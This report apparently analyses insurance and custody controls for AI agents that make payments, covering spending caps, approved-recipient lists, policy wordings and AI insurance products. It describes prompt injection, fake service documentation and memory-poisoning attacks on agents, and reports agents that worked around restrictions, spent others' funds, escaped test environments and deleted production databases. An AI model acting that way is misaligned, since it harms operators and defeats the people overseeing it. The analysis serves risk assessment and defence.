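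The fake service result is the most worrying because the agent had no suspicious order to refuse. Its task was to move tokens, and the documentation it consulted listed a fraudulent service for doing so. A more capable model may be better at spotting strange instructions but no better at telling which of two plausible addresses is genuine. Software that checked the recipient against an approved list stopped the deposit.

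Attackers can also plant false information in an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes such attacks on crypto agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among the methods that four research teams used to break agents within ten days in July 2026, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

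When an attacker plants a false memory in an agent, the insurer may face a loss months after the deception. For example, the attacker might insert a note in December saying that the owner has approved a new supplier, and the agent might pay that supplier in March, when a different insurance policy is in force. The payment would match the agent's notes, so it could look legitimate until somebody asked the owner. If the attacker had since deleted the note, an investigator might conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

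These experiments measure the chance that one attack succeeds, but an insurer needs to know the chance of a loss in a year. At 0.18% per attack, an agent that faces ten independent attacks a year has about a 2% chance of at least one loss, and an agent that faces 1,000 has about an 84% chance. Nobody knows whether a typical agent faces closer to ten attacks a year or 1,000.

### What the record cannot give an insurer

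An insurer calculates a loss rate by dividing the number of losses by the number of agents at risk and the time they were at risk. Insurers lack both the loss count and the exposure data for AI agents. Five losses a year would mean a 0.5% annual risk among 1,000 agents and a 0.0005% risk among a million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that histories of closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist, so insurers cannot use their own claims records instead.

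**How many agents hold assets.** Li reports that Moltbook had more than 2.8 million registered agents by early March 2026, but registration on a forum does not show that an agent has a wallet. The figure may also overstate the number of separate operators. The Moltbook leak exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens but only 35,000 e-mail addresses, which suggests some people ran many agents.

The trading event that Barton and colleagues studied is one of the rare cases where the number of agents is known. But 3,505 agents over 21 days amount to only about 200 agent-years. Even if thieves had taken nothing from any of them, an insurer could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the annual theft rate was below about 1.5%. That result would also apply only to the design used in the event, in which agents could trade but could not withdraw money.

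**How much they hold.** Anyone can see the balance of a blockchain address, but not whether a person or an agent controls it. Agents that spend from cards leave no public record. Users in Barton and colleagues' study committed more than 5,000 ether, about 1.4 ether per agent, but people who join an experimental tournament may risk much less than a company that gives an agent its payments budget.

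The known cases probably include too many memecoins and public stunts, and too few routine errors in accounts departments. Freysa, aixbt, Grok and Lobstar Wilde all operated in public, and three of the four lost their money in front of an audience on X or in a game. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier $20,000 has little reason to announce it.

Some operators do not know about their own losses. OpenAI employs people to look for misbehaviour and still took three months to find the spending on Sepolia. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two other newly disclosed incidents critical and had also taken months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, most of them unrelated to wallets. A company without such audits would appear safer in the statistics because it would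 find fewer incidents.

There is no common rule on what companies must publish. OpenAI itself says the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing this kind of behaviour, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. An insurer that compared two developers by their published incidents would therefore penalise the more candid one.

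## Which custody controls still work when the signer is an AI agent

Nobody has a reliable loss rate for AI agents, so an underwriter has to judge an agent's wallet mainly by its controls. Custodians designed their existing controls for human signers, and several depend on the signer noticing that a request looks wrong.

### Protecting a key and limiting its user

Key protection, such as a vault, keeps a private key away from everyone except its authorised user. A limit on authority, such as a $5,000 ceiling on payments, restricts what that user can do with the key.

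Custody underwriting developed around protecting keys. Lockton's list of what cold storage insurance typically covers includes destroyed devices and copied keys, but not an honest signer paying the wrong person. Custodians also limited their employees' authority, but an insurer could treat those limits as a backup to the employees' own judgement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, points out that traditional key management assumes a human user who can recognise and resist social engineering. An attacker may get an agent to misuse a key without stealing it, by writing text that redirects the agent when it reads it.

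The public losses fit this pattern. In the aixbt, Grok wallet and Lobstar Wilde cases, software that was allowed to move the money moved it, so storing the key more securely would not have prevented the loss. No one has reported that a thief copied a key in any of these cases.

Key protection still matters because ordinary wallet theft continues and because limits on the agent's transactions depend on it. *Proof-Gated Signing* tests a guard, a program between the agent and the key that signs only transactions that satisfy the owner's rules. The guard offers no protection if the agent holds the key and can send transactions by another route, so an operator has to keep the key from the agent as well as from thieves.

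A spending limit deserves credit from an underwriter only if something outside the agent enforces it. Telling the agent not to overspend is not enough, since two of the four kinds of unintended behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) consisted of Claude working around a restriction. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing such limits as close to the wallet as possible, which leaves fewer ways around them.

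| Control | With an AI agent as signer | What an underwriter should check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module or split key | Works, and keeps the key from the agent too | Whether it signs any request in the right format |
| Spending cap | Works | Who can change it, and whether it covers running totals |
| Approved-recipient list | Works | Who can add a recipient |
| Delay | Works for large or unusual payments | Who watches the queue and can cancel |
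| Separate small wallets | Work | Refills, and logins that several wallets share |
| Reconciliation | Works, and software can run it continuously | Whether it relies on the agent's own report |
| Emergency revocation | Works | Whether it takes effect without the agent's cooperation |
| Air gap | Works only for money the agent does not need at once | Whether software alone can move money out of cold storage |
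| Quorum of people | Works, but slows every payment it applies to | Whether approvers see evidence the agent did not write |
| Quorum of copies of one model | Adds little | What the copies have in common |
| Staff vetting | Has a partial counterpart in model evaluations | Whether the tests used this model with these tools |

### Limits that software can enforce

A spending cap limits an AI agent just as it limits a thief or a careless employee. The software only checks whether the payment exceeds the cap, so the cap holds whether the cause is theft, deception, a misplaced decimal point or disobedience.

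Approved-recipient lists also work whatever causes a bad payment, but they restrict only where money goes. If an agent pays a genuine supplier ten times the right amount, the list won't stop the payment. The operator is more likely to recover the money from an honest supplier than from a thief.

*Proof-Gated Signing* reports how a fixed list of approved contracts, functions and recipients performed in 260 scripted scenarios on a test blockchain, 140 of them harmful and 120 legitimate. The list stopped 71% of the harmful scenarios and reduced the total loss from $12.18 million to $558,000. It also blocked a sixth of the legitimate ones, because they used honest trading venues that were not on the list. The same researcher designed the attacks and the guard, and most of the attacks used unlisted contracts, so a list could do much worse against real attackers.

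All 40 attacks that got past the list used approved contracts. In some of them, the owner of a token raised its transfer fee to between 30% and 90% after the agent's software checked the payment but before the blockchain processed it. The recipient was approved, but the fee could divert most of the money. A preview of the transaction did not help, because it showed the old fee.

The guard dealt with this by attaching conditions to each transaction. If the payee would receive less than expected, or the wallet would lose more than expected, the wallet cancelled the whole transaction. Attackers gained nothing in any of the 50 scenarios in which something changed between the check and the payment. The conditions added a fraction of a second and about 10 cents to $3 in network fees to each transaction, depending on how busy the network was. That is trivial for a company moving thousands of dollars,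 but too much for an agent that buys data for a cent at a time, unless it uses a cheaper network.

An operator whose list of approved recipients keeps blocking honest suppliers will be tempted to let the agent add recipients itself. A fraudster then only has to persuade the agent twice, once to add a recipient and once to pay it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, avoids this by requiring human authorisation for any change that broadens an agent's permissions. But an agent may have several spending policies at once, and the software approves a payment if any one of them allows it. Suppose the everyday policy allows $500 per payment and somebody forgot to delete an emergency policy that allows $20,000. The agent can still make a $20,000 payment, so an underwriter needs to find the most permissive policy in force.

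Delays suit large payments and the first payment to any recipient, where an hour's wait does little harm. They give the operator a chance to cancel, but conditions can change during the wait, so the software should check the payment again when the delay ends.

Separate small wallets may suit agents better than they suit people, because software can manage hundreds of them without confusion. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, describes pre-funded wallets that let an agent spend up to a capped budget without approval for each transaction. If a company gives each of 20 agents its own $5,000 instead of letting them share $100,000, a fraudster who deceives one agent can take only $5,000. But if one password controls all 20 wallets, a thief who steals it can still take the full $100,000.

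A company can combine these limits in a single smart contract. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how Safe wallets do this. The agent can spend alone within a cap and a rate limit, using only approved contracts, while anything larger needs approval from a quorum of owners. The limits hold even if the agent's reasoning fails, but they do not protect the owners from deception, as when attackers altered Safe's web page in the Bybit theft.

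### What a cap leaves open

Capping the balance of an agent's wallet does not cap the operator's losses if the wallet is refilled automatically. Suppose an operator buys $10,000 of cover because its agent's wallet is capped at $10,000, and software refills the wallet to that amount every morning. On Monday, a fraudster convinces the agent that he is a supplier, and the agent pays him the whole balance that day and every day after. If the operator notices on Friday evening, it has lost $50,000 and must bear $40,000 of that itself.

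The operator could halve this loss to $25,000 by halving the balance, or cut it to $10,000 by noticing the fraud on Monday evening. Better still, the operator could limit the week's total funding, including the opening balance, to $15,000. The fraudster could then take no more than $15,000 that week, even if nobody noticed. But the agent would run out of money in a busy week, and somebody would have to decide whether to give it more.

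A cap on total losses has the same weakness if it resets too often. In one group of attacks in *Proof-Gated Signing*, the agent made 20 to 30 trades on a venue that took about 1.8% of each. Each loss was too small to break the rules for individual transactions. A $5,000 session budget limited the attacker's gain to $4,760 at most, compared with up to $10,800 without a guard. But the budget applies to each session separately, so an attacker who repeated the attack in five sessions could take almost $24,000.

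Such a budget can also block honest users' trades. In five simulated sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, ordinary trading fees gradually used up the $5,000 budget, and the guard began blocking valid trades in three of the sessions. An operator could raise the budget or reset it more often, but either change would let an attacker take more.

On Ethereum and similar blockchains, an owner can also permit a contract to withdraw tokens later. Granting that permission moves no tokens, so a cap that adds up payments records it as zero, even if the permission is unlimited. In several of the scripted attacks, the agent gave a contract this permission and the attacker emptied the wallet afterwards. The guard prevented untrusted contracts from keeping such permissions. An underwriter should ask whether an operator's cap counts an outstanding permission as money already spent.

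Even a perfect cap limits only what leaves the wallet, not what the operator owes others. An agent with $10,000 might order $80,000 of inventory and pay a $5,000 deposit, and the supplier might then sue for the rest. Or the agent might leave $2,000 in the wallet that was due on a customer's loan, and the lender might then sell $60,000 of the customer's collateral.

A cap on the agent's own balance would also have done nothing in the OpenAI case, because the model had no funded wallet and spent a stranger's test tokens. An insurer can therefore base a first-party limit on the balance and the refills, but a liability limit has to reflect which contracts the agent can enter, whose accounts it can reach, and who relies on it to pay on time.

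### Air gaps, copied models and vetting

Cold storage keeps the key on an air-gapped device, so somebody has to carry each transaction to the device and bring back the signature. An agent that must pay within seconds cannot use such a key, and connecting the device to the agent would remove the air gap.

Cold storage remains useful for money the agent does not need yet. A company could keep $2 million in cold storage, put $20,000 in the agent's wallet, and have an employee move more when necessary. An insurer could treat the $2 million much like any other cold storage and assess the agent only for the $20,000 and its refills. The arrangement depends most on the employee who approves refills. If the agent can talk that employee into sending $500,000 for an "urgent purchase", the money in cold storage is at risk too.

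An operator could run three copies of one AI model and require two of them to approve each payment, but this quorum would protect against much less than the two-of-three rule that custodians use. The copies have the same training, so a message that deceives one will often deceive the others. Similarly, adding human signers barely reduces the chance of theft when they all rely on the same screen.

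The copies would still catch some errors. A model's output varies between runs, so if one copy misplaces a decimal point by chance, another may detect it. The copies are least useful against an attacker, who can look for a message that fools the model nearly every time.

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, a Claude model reviewed transactions before signing and stopped 58% of the attacks in a subset of 60. It approved every scripted deposit with the fake service for moving tokens between blockchains, the same deception that had fooled both Claude agents. A simple rule about how much value could leave the wallet blocked all of these deposits. The rule also blocks genuine services, which take money in the same way, unless the owner approves them in advance.

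Giving the reviewer more information sometimes made its decisions worse. In one attack, a trading venue's code was replaced after the check. The reviewer approved the trade in two of five cases when it saw only the proposed transaction, and in all five when it also saw a preview. A plausible reason is that the preview showed the venue's old, harmless code. Five cases are too few to measure the effect.

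Using models from different companies should make their errors less alike, but it may not help much if they all read the same forged invoice and none can look up the supplier's address elsewhere. A reviewer that checks the address against the company's own records adds more protection than another model with the same information, and the reviewer need not be an AI model. Insurers also have reason to care about shared models because one model could cause losses at many companies at once (PYMNTS, *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?*, 2026).

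Staff vetting has no exact equivalent for an AI agent. A background check looks for past dishonesty, debts or a false identity. A model has none of these, but developers and outside testers can examine how it behaves when a task gives it the opportunity to break a rule. This can be more thorough than vetting, because testers can give a model 10,000 such opportunities, which an employer cannot do with a job applicant. One set of tests also applies to every copy of a model.

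The results are harder to rely on, however. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls evaluations of this kind "still nascent". They have to establish whether a model will misbehave, which is harder than establishing what it can do. A model may also behave differently with other tools or instructions, and a developer can replace it during the policy term, so the agent may no longer be running the model that was tested.

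After an employee passes a background check, the risk of losing their salary and reputation or going to prison still discourages theft. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so an insurer should use evaluations to compare models but should not accept a good result in place of a cap.

### What human approval costs

A person who approves payments can still judge whether a payment makes sense, which fixed rules cannot do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* distinguishes between what software can decide reliably, such as whether an amount is below a cap or a recipient is on a list, and matters of judgement, such as whether the company needed what the agent bought. For matters of judgement, it recommends measures including signed records, alerts for unusual activity and referral to a person.

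AI agents can transact faster than people can intervene. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from Lockton that human safeguards are becoming less effective and that autonomous transactions could change how insurers underwrite and price. Chubb, an insurer, similarly warns in a guide for risk managers that AI incidents unfold faster than companies can respond and that errors repeat across transactions. The concern about speed is sound, although brokers and insurers may gain from new products for new risks. The attackers at Binance emptied five wallets of XRP in four minutes, before an employee could have received an alert, found a laptop and logged in to stop them.

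An agent's speed makes little difference to a spending cap or a recipient list, because software applies these before each payment. Speed weakens controls that rely on somebody noticing a problem afterwards or on a reviewer keeping up with the volume. An underwriter concerned about speed should ask the operator how much an agent could lose before a person checked its activity.

Requiring approval for everything would restore the human check, but it can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent makes 500 payments a day of $20 each, and one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent or wrong and loses the full amount. The expected loss is $1 a day, which is the most that approvals could save. If each approval takes one minute and the employee is paid $30 an hour, reviewing all the payments takes more than eight hours and costs $250 a day.

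Large payments are different. Let *A* be the amount of a payment, *p* the chance that it is bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer detects this, and *k* the cost of the review. Review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *A* > *k*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, *d* at 50% and *k* at $0.50, the break-even amount is $10,000. A reviewer who has grown used to approving everything might detect only 10% of bad payments, which would raise the break-even amount to $50,000. Detection can also fall if the reviewer sees only the agent's own explanation, as with Stripe's Link. Reviewing fewer payments, with better evidence for each, could therefore prevent more loss for the same money.

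The formula leaves out losses from delay, which could justify a higher threshold. While a payment waits for review, a trading agent may miss the price it wanted, or a shop may run out of stock. The formula also leaves out what an insurer charges for uncertainty on top of expected loss, so the insurer may want a person to review payments well below $10,000. The threshold should also apply to the running total for each recipient, because attackers can split payments to stay below it.

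Custodians have used caps, approved lists and review thresholds for years, so agents probably require less change than many people in finance expect. In a survey described in Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments*, 65% of respondents thought payments by agents would need "an entirely new model for authorization". The harder part is commercial, because an operator that requires approval for every payment gives up most of the speed it wanted, while a competitor with looser limits may look more efficient for years before it has a large loss. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes adoption as still at an early stage, so most operators have yet to decide how much freedom to give their agents.

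## Do existing policies cover an agent's actions?

An agent may pay the wrong party even if its operator has set sensible caps and approvals. Whether one of the operator's business policies covers the loss depends partly on how the policy treats AI. Affirmative cover expressly promises to pay for losses caused by AI. An exclusion removes losses that the policy would otherwise cover. If the wording neither mentions nor excludes AI, the policy may still pay because the loss fits its ordinary terms, which insurers call silent cover.

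Most insurers have not yet addressed AI in their policy wordings, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Chubb tells risk managers that many organisations carry "silent AI risk" without knowing it. Wording that doesn't mention AI can help a policyholder, because courts tend to read ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy. But the loss must still come from an event the policy insures, and an agent can lose money without one.

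### A $200,000 mistake with no thief

Suppose a wholesaler gives an agent a login to its stablecoin wallet and lets it pay approved suppliers without a person's sign-off. The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends one of them $200,000 that the wholesaler owes the other. The recipient is insolvent and cannot return the money. Nobody broke into the wallet or lied to the agent, and the payment was within the agent's spending limit.

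The wholesaler might first claim on its crime policy. Standard US crime forms define theft as an unlawful taking, and the recipient took nothing. Keeping a mistaken payment can be unlawful, but the insurer would reply that the money was gone before anyone did anything wrong. Cover for dishonest employees doesn't help either. The agent was not dishonest, and even if it had knowingly broken its instructions, it would not count as an employee, because the forms define an employee as a natural person.

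A cyber policy usually requires a security event, such as unauthorised access. The wholesaler could argue that it never authorised the agent to pay the wrong supplier, so the agent exceeded its access. The insurer would answer that the agent used its own login to do the kind of thing the login was for. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a real loss with the same difficulty. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds, using a valid access token that had too many permissions. Because there was no attacker, there may have been no security event to trigger a cyber policy. Even if the wholesaler won the argument, it might recover little, since cyber policies generally exclude the lost money itself.

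Professional liability and technology E&O policies cover honest mistakes, but only when someone else makes a claim because of them. The wholesaler lost its own money. The unpaid supplier will demand $200,000, but liability insurers do not pay ordinary debts, so the wholesaler pays twice and recovers nothing. This incident could easily trigger no policy at all, although Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that many AI incidents may trigger several at once.

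The answer changes if the money belonged to a client. If a bookkeeping firm's agent had made the same payment from a client's wallet, the client could sue for negligence, and the firm would naturally claim on its professional liability policy. Chubb notes that an organisation may be held responsible because it authorised the AI system and relied on it, even if the vendor contributed to the failure. The firm should still check whether its policy excludes money lost in transfers, as some technology policies do for clients' money as well as the policyholder's own.

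The answer also depends on whether someone deceived the agent. If a fraudster had sent it false bank details, the loss would look like the "fraudulent instruction" that Chubb lists under crime cover. Salangsang reports that leading cyber insurers now confirm that their cover for fraudulent transfers applies to instructions sent through deepfakes. But these clauses are often written for cases where a fraudster deceives an employee, so an operator needs wording that also covers cases where a fraudster deceives its software.

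An agent may also repeat an error many times before anyone notices. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, note that it can be hard to decide whether repeated AI errors count as one claim or many. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent makes 40 wrong payments of $5,000 instead of one of $200,000, and the policy has a deductible of $25,000 per claim. The insurer pays $175,000 if the errors count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 40, because each is then below the deductible. With larger errors, the insurer benefits from treating them as one claim, because a single limit then applies to them all.

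### What insurers changed in 2026

By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber wordings, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). For the most part they were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions:

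- **QBE** said that its cyber policies still cover the resulting losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Its global head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".
- **Beazley** said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies, and that it was developing new cover as risks emerged.
- **MSIG**'s head of cyber for North America said that insurers would need to review their wording continually as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

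QBE's position would help an operator whose agent exposed a password that a hacker then used. It does little for the wholesaler, whose loss involved no conventional cyber incident. Reuters also found some insurers discussing narrower exclusions. One concerns an agent that works as designed and makes a costly decision, a situation very close to the wholesaler's. Some insurers may classify this as a non-cyber event.

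The cyber insurer Coalition went further in December. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) describes policy amendments that expressly cover AI errors in technology services. The technology E&O cover applies if a customer sues over harm caused by a hallucination (a false statement the AI presents as fact). For the policyholder's own losses, Coalition added cover for "LLMjacking", in which attackers hijack a company's AI accounts and run up usage charges. That cover pays the charges, which is different from replacing money an agent has sent away.

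General liability insurance, which most businesses carry, went in the other direction. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for much of the US market, released its first exclusions for generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add them. *Does my business insurance cover AI errors?*, a guide from InsureYourAgent, a site about agent insurance, describes the two main forms. CG 40 47 excludes AI-related claims under both Coverage A (bodily injury and property damage) and Coverage B ("personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims). CG 40 48 excludes them only under Coverage B.

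Neither form makes much difference to a purely financial loss, because general liability insurance seldom covers one. The standard policy defines property damage in terms of tangible property, and stablecoins are not tangible. The exclusions matter when an agent's payments have physical or reputational consequences. If an agent failed to pay for heating in a client's warehouse and the pipes burst, CG 40 47 could remove cover for the water damage. If the agent publicly accused a supplier of fraud during a billing dispute, either form could remove cover for the defamation claim.

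AI exclusions in professional liability (E&O) policies are a bigger threat to operators that handle clients' money. Salangsang cites filings in which major insurers sought approval for such exclusions in E&O policies and in directors' and officers' policies, which cover managers against claims over how they run a company. Some would exclude any claim that results from the use of AI. InsureYourAgent associates this "absolute" wording with the insurer W.R. Berkley, but reports that Hiscox expressly covered AI-related claims in its technology policy in 2025. If two bookkeeping firms use the same agent and it makes the same mistake at both, one firm could therefore be covered and the other not, even if their policies have the same name.

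The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Old policies for new technology* that filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to add it at a future renewal, perhaps with little warning. An insurer that has filed an exclusion may therefore not be using it yet. Some insurers instead require policyholders to disclose how they use and govern AI as a condition of cover, so an operator with poor governance could have its claim denied as well as pay a higher premium.

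Express wording can also come with a low sublimit. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million programme that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, which would cover one $200,000 mistake but not three.

### Policies written for AI agents

Specialist products differ most in whether they reimburse the operator for money its own agent moved or pay only when someone else makes a claim. The last column gives the most likely reading of each product, because most of the sellers' published material is promotional and only the policy wording binds an insurer.

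| Product | Trigger | Insurer behind it | Would it repay the wholesaler's $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures such as hallucinations, data leaks and faulty tool actions | Traditional insurers, not named | Probably not directly, though a claim against the agent's developer might succeed |
| aiSure | AI-specific failures such as a model performing below expectations | Munich Re | Unlikely for one wrong payment |
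| Armilla's liability policy | Claims and legal costs caused by an AI failure | Chaucer, at Lloyd's | No |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Not named at launch | Possibly |
| Harbor | An agent "fails or causes a loss" | Not named at launch | Unclear |

**Cowbell's** policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, announced in November 2026 and available from 1 January 2027, comes closest to covering the wholesaler. Its definition of an "AI Incident" includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output, so cover does not depend on there being an intruder. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists a benefit called Direct Transaction Loss, which pays for unrecovered funds "lost through manipulation, unapproved actions, or control failures".

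That list is narrower than the definition of an AI Incident. Manipulation covers deception, and unapproved actions should cover most disobedience, but the list less clearly covers a plain mistake. The wholesaler's agent paid the wrong supplier, but that supplier was on the approved list and the amount was under the cap, so the payment needed no approval and no control failed. An insurer could accept that the inaccurate payment was an AI Incident and pay for the investigation, yet refuse to replace the $200,000.

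One of Cowbell's examples partly supports the wholesaler. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a payments agent that misreads approval statuses and pays duplicate invoices and cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation and cannot return all the money. But the agent in that example misread approvals that existed, and an operator that removed approvals to save time might have a weaker claim. A buyer should also ask whether "funds" includes stablecoins and other crypto assets.

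Bacudo reports that Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, meaning the insurer has no ordinary licence in the customer's state. Non-admitted insurance is legal and common for new risks, and it lets insurers change wordings and prices quickly, but the state's guarantee fund will usually not pay claims if the insurer fails.

**Armilla** sells liability insurance for companies that use AI, along with a guarantee that AI vendors can offer to their customers. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes the guarantee as a contractual promise of performance backed by a group of reinsurers. The liability policy covers "legal costs and liabilities caused by AI failures". It could help the bookkeeping firm when its client sued, but not the wholesaler, because nobody is suing the wholesaler for negligence. Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's insurers authorise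 to issue policies on their behalf, so its customers know whose capital backs their policies.

aiSure and Armilla both cover models that perform worse than expected. CX Today's *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond* quotes Armilla's chief executive as saying that the company assesses how likely a model is to degrade, then compensates the customer if it does. This type of cover suits frequent small errors better than a single expensive error. Suppose a developer guarantees that its agent will get no more than 1% of payments wrong. If the agent makes 10,000 payments and gets 60 wrong, its error rate is 0.6%, so it has met the guarantee even if one of the 60 cost $200,000.

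Harbor, a San Francisco startup, announced $10 million of seed funding in October 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), it inventories a company's agents, blocks decisions that break the company's rules, and insures the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to put its own money behind that risk. If the seed funding were all it had, 50 losses of $200,000 would exhaust it, so a customer needs to know whether a larger insurer backs Harbor. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* reports that cover from Klaimee, founded in 2026, applies when an agent acts on its own, and that a firm called Algorithmic Insurance Services arranges the insurance capacity.

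Limits and exclusions are the hardest terms to compare. Cowbell and Harbor announced neither a limit nor a full list of exclusions, and Armilla advertises "high aggregate limits" without giving a figure. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer express AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, provided that they work together. An operator comparing these products should ask for the complete policy form and check whether it would cover the misdirected payment before looking at the price.

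### AIUC-1 as a condition of cover

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) bases its insurance on certification to a standard called AIUC-1. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as an open standard with 50 requirements, modelled partly on SOC 2, the audit report that many custodians already hold. In February 2026 AIUC used the standard to insure ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, against financial loss from hallucinations and against data leaks.

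AgentInsured, a site that follows the market, reports that the audit includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and checks on governance documents, data handling and the company's ability to respond to incidents. VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* reports that AIUC uses such tests when setting the price. The audit is a stricter condition than a questionnaire because the applicant has to show how the agent behaves as well as describe its controls.

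AgentInsured lists "faulty tool actions" among the losses covered. A payment is a tool action, so this could include the wholesaler's mistake, but both AgentInsured and Fortune's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) treat AIUC's product as liability cover. The policyholder is therefore most likely the developer, as with ElevenLabs. The wholesaler's best route would be to claim against whoever sold it the agent. It would have to prove that the agent was defective, and the sales contract might cap the seller's liability at a few months' fees.

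Passing 5,000 simulated attacks is limited evidence that an agent with a wallet is safe from payment fraud, because the attacks also test for leaks, defamation and other failures. If 500 of them concerned payments and the agent resisted every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per attack, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent facing ten independent attacks a year would have a nearly 6% chance of at least one loss. Simulated attacks also don't measure how often an agent pays the wrong supplier when nobody is attacking it.

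Like a custodian's certificates, an AIUC-1 certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. Harbor says it measures an agent again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. An operator relying on an AIUC-1 certificate should find out which changes it must report, and whether cover continues while it waits for a new test.

### BDIC's AgentCover Pro

AgentCover Pro's reported coverage fits a crypto agent better than any of the policies above. Catenaa's *BDIC Unveils AgentCover Pro for AI Payments* (2026) reports that the product covers agent failures, unauthorised transactions, flaws in smart contracts, attacks on the bridges that move tokens between blockchains, and swings in the value of stablecoins. "Agent failures" could include the wholesaler's mistake, but it is hard to find out who would pay the claim.

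The issuer is the Blockchain Deposit Insurance Corporation (BDIC), a private company based in Hong Kong. Its name resembles that of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US government agency that insures bank deposits, but no government backs BDIC's promises. The FDIC does not protect an agent's stablecoins either. BDIC (2026) reported in March that the FDIC's chairman had proposed a rule to deny deposit insurance to people who hold stablecoins.

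In March 2025 the Bermuda Monetary Authority put BDIC on its list of unauthorised firms. Its *Public Warning* (2025) responded to articles that presented BDIC as a Bermuda company about to launch an insurance platform, and stated that BDIC had no licence there and was not on the register of companies. BDIC (2025) replied that reports of its approval had been premature and its application was still active. Intelligent Insurer's *BDIC claims BMA application hit ‘unexpected delays’* (2025) carried a similar explanation. The warning does not rule out a licence elsewhere, so a buyer should check the Hong Kong Insurance Authority's register for BDIC.

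BDIC did not name a licensed insurer when it announced AgentCover Pro in February 2026, or at the launch reported in March by Catenaa's *BDIC Launches AgentCover Pro for AI Payments* (2026). In a June press release, published by Invezz as *Crypto insurer BDIC expands MGA network, announces partnerships update* (2026), BDIC's founder referred to partners with strong ratings and to "effectively unlimited" capacity, although no insurer has unlimited capacity. The release did not name an insurer or mention any paid claims.

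According to the same release, BDIC's deposit insurance covers up to $20,000, and a "33% Insurance Reserve Pool" backs its obligations. If AgentCover Pro has the same ceiling, the wholesaler would recover at most a tenth of its loss. A reserve equal to a third of all cover would be generous for independent losses, provided the money exists and BDIC cannot spend it on something else. A licensed insurer has to prove both to a regulator. Until BDIC can show a policy that names a licensed insurer, an operator should budget as if its agent's wallet were uninsured.

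## How to price an agent that has no claims history

Suppose an operator wants $10,000 of cover for an agent's wallet, and the insurer believes only that the yearly chance of losing the whole balance is between 0.5% and 20%. The expected yearly loss is between $50 and $2,000. A range this wide is realistic. Attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time in Uchibeke's replayed contest. At that rate, if each success emptied the wallet, about three attacks a year would produce the lower figure and about 120 the higher one, and both attack counts are plausible.

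Averaging over the range doesn't help much, because the result depends on how the insurer weights the probabilities. If it weights them all equally, the average is 10.25% and the expected loss is $1,025. If it gives each doubling of the risk equal weight, so that 0.5% to 1% counts as much as 10% to 20%, the expected loss is about $529. An operator with good reason to think its own risk is near 0.5% will refuse a premium based on either figure.

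A cap on the wallet limits what the insurer can pay, but the insurer still needs to know the loss rate to set the right price. An insurer that covered 1,000 such wallets for $529 each would collect $529,000. Claims would average $50,000 a year if the loss rate were at the bottom of the range and $2 million if it were at the top. The insurer would have to watch about 600 similar wallets for a year without a loss to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.5%.

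Insurers meanwhile ask about things they can check. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions AI policies, access controls and staff training. The answers help rank applicants, but they don't show whether the best applicant should pay $100 or $1,000. Many insurers have instead asked regulators to let them exclude the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a report that US state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests.

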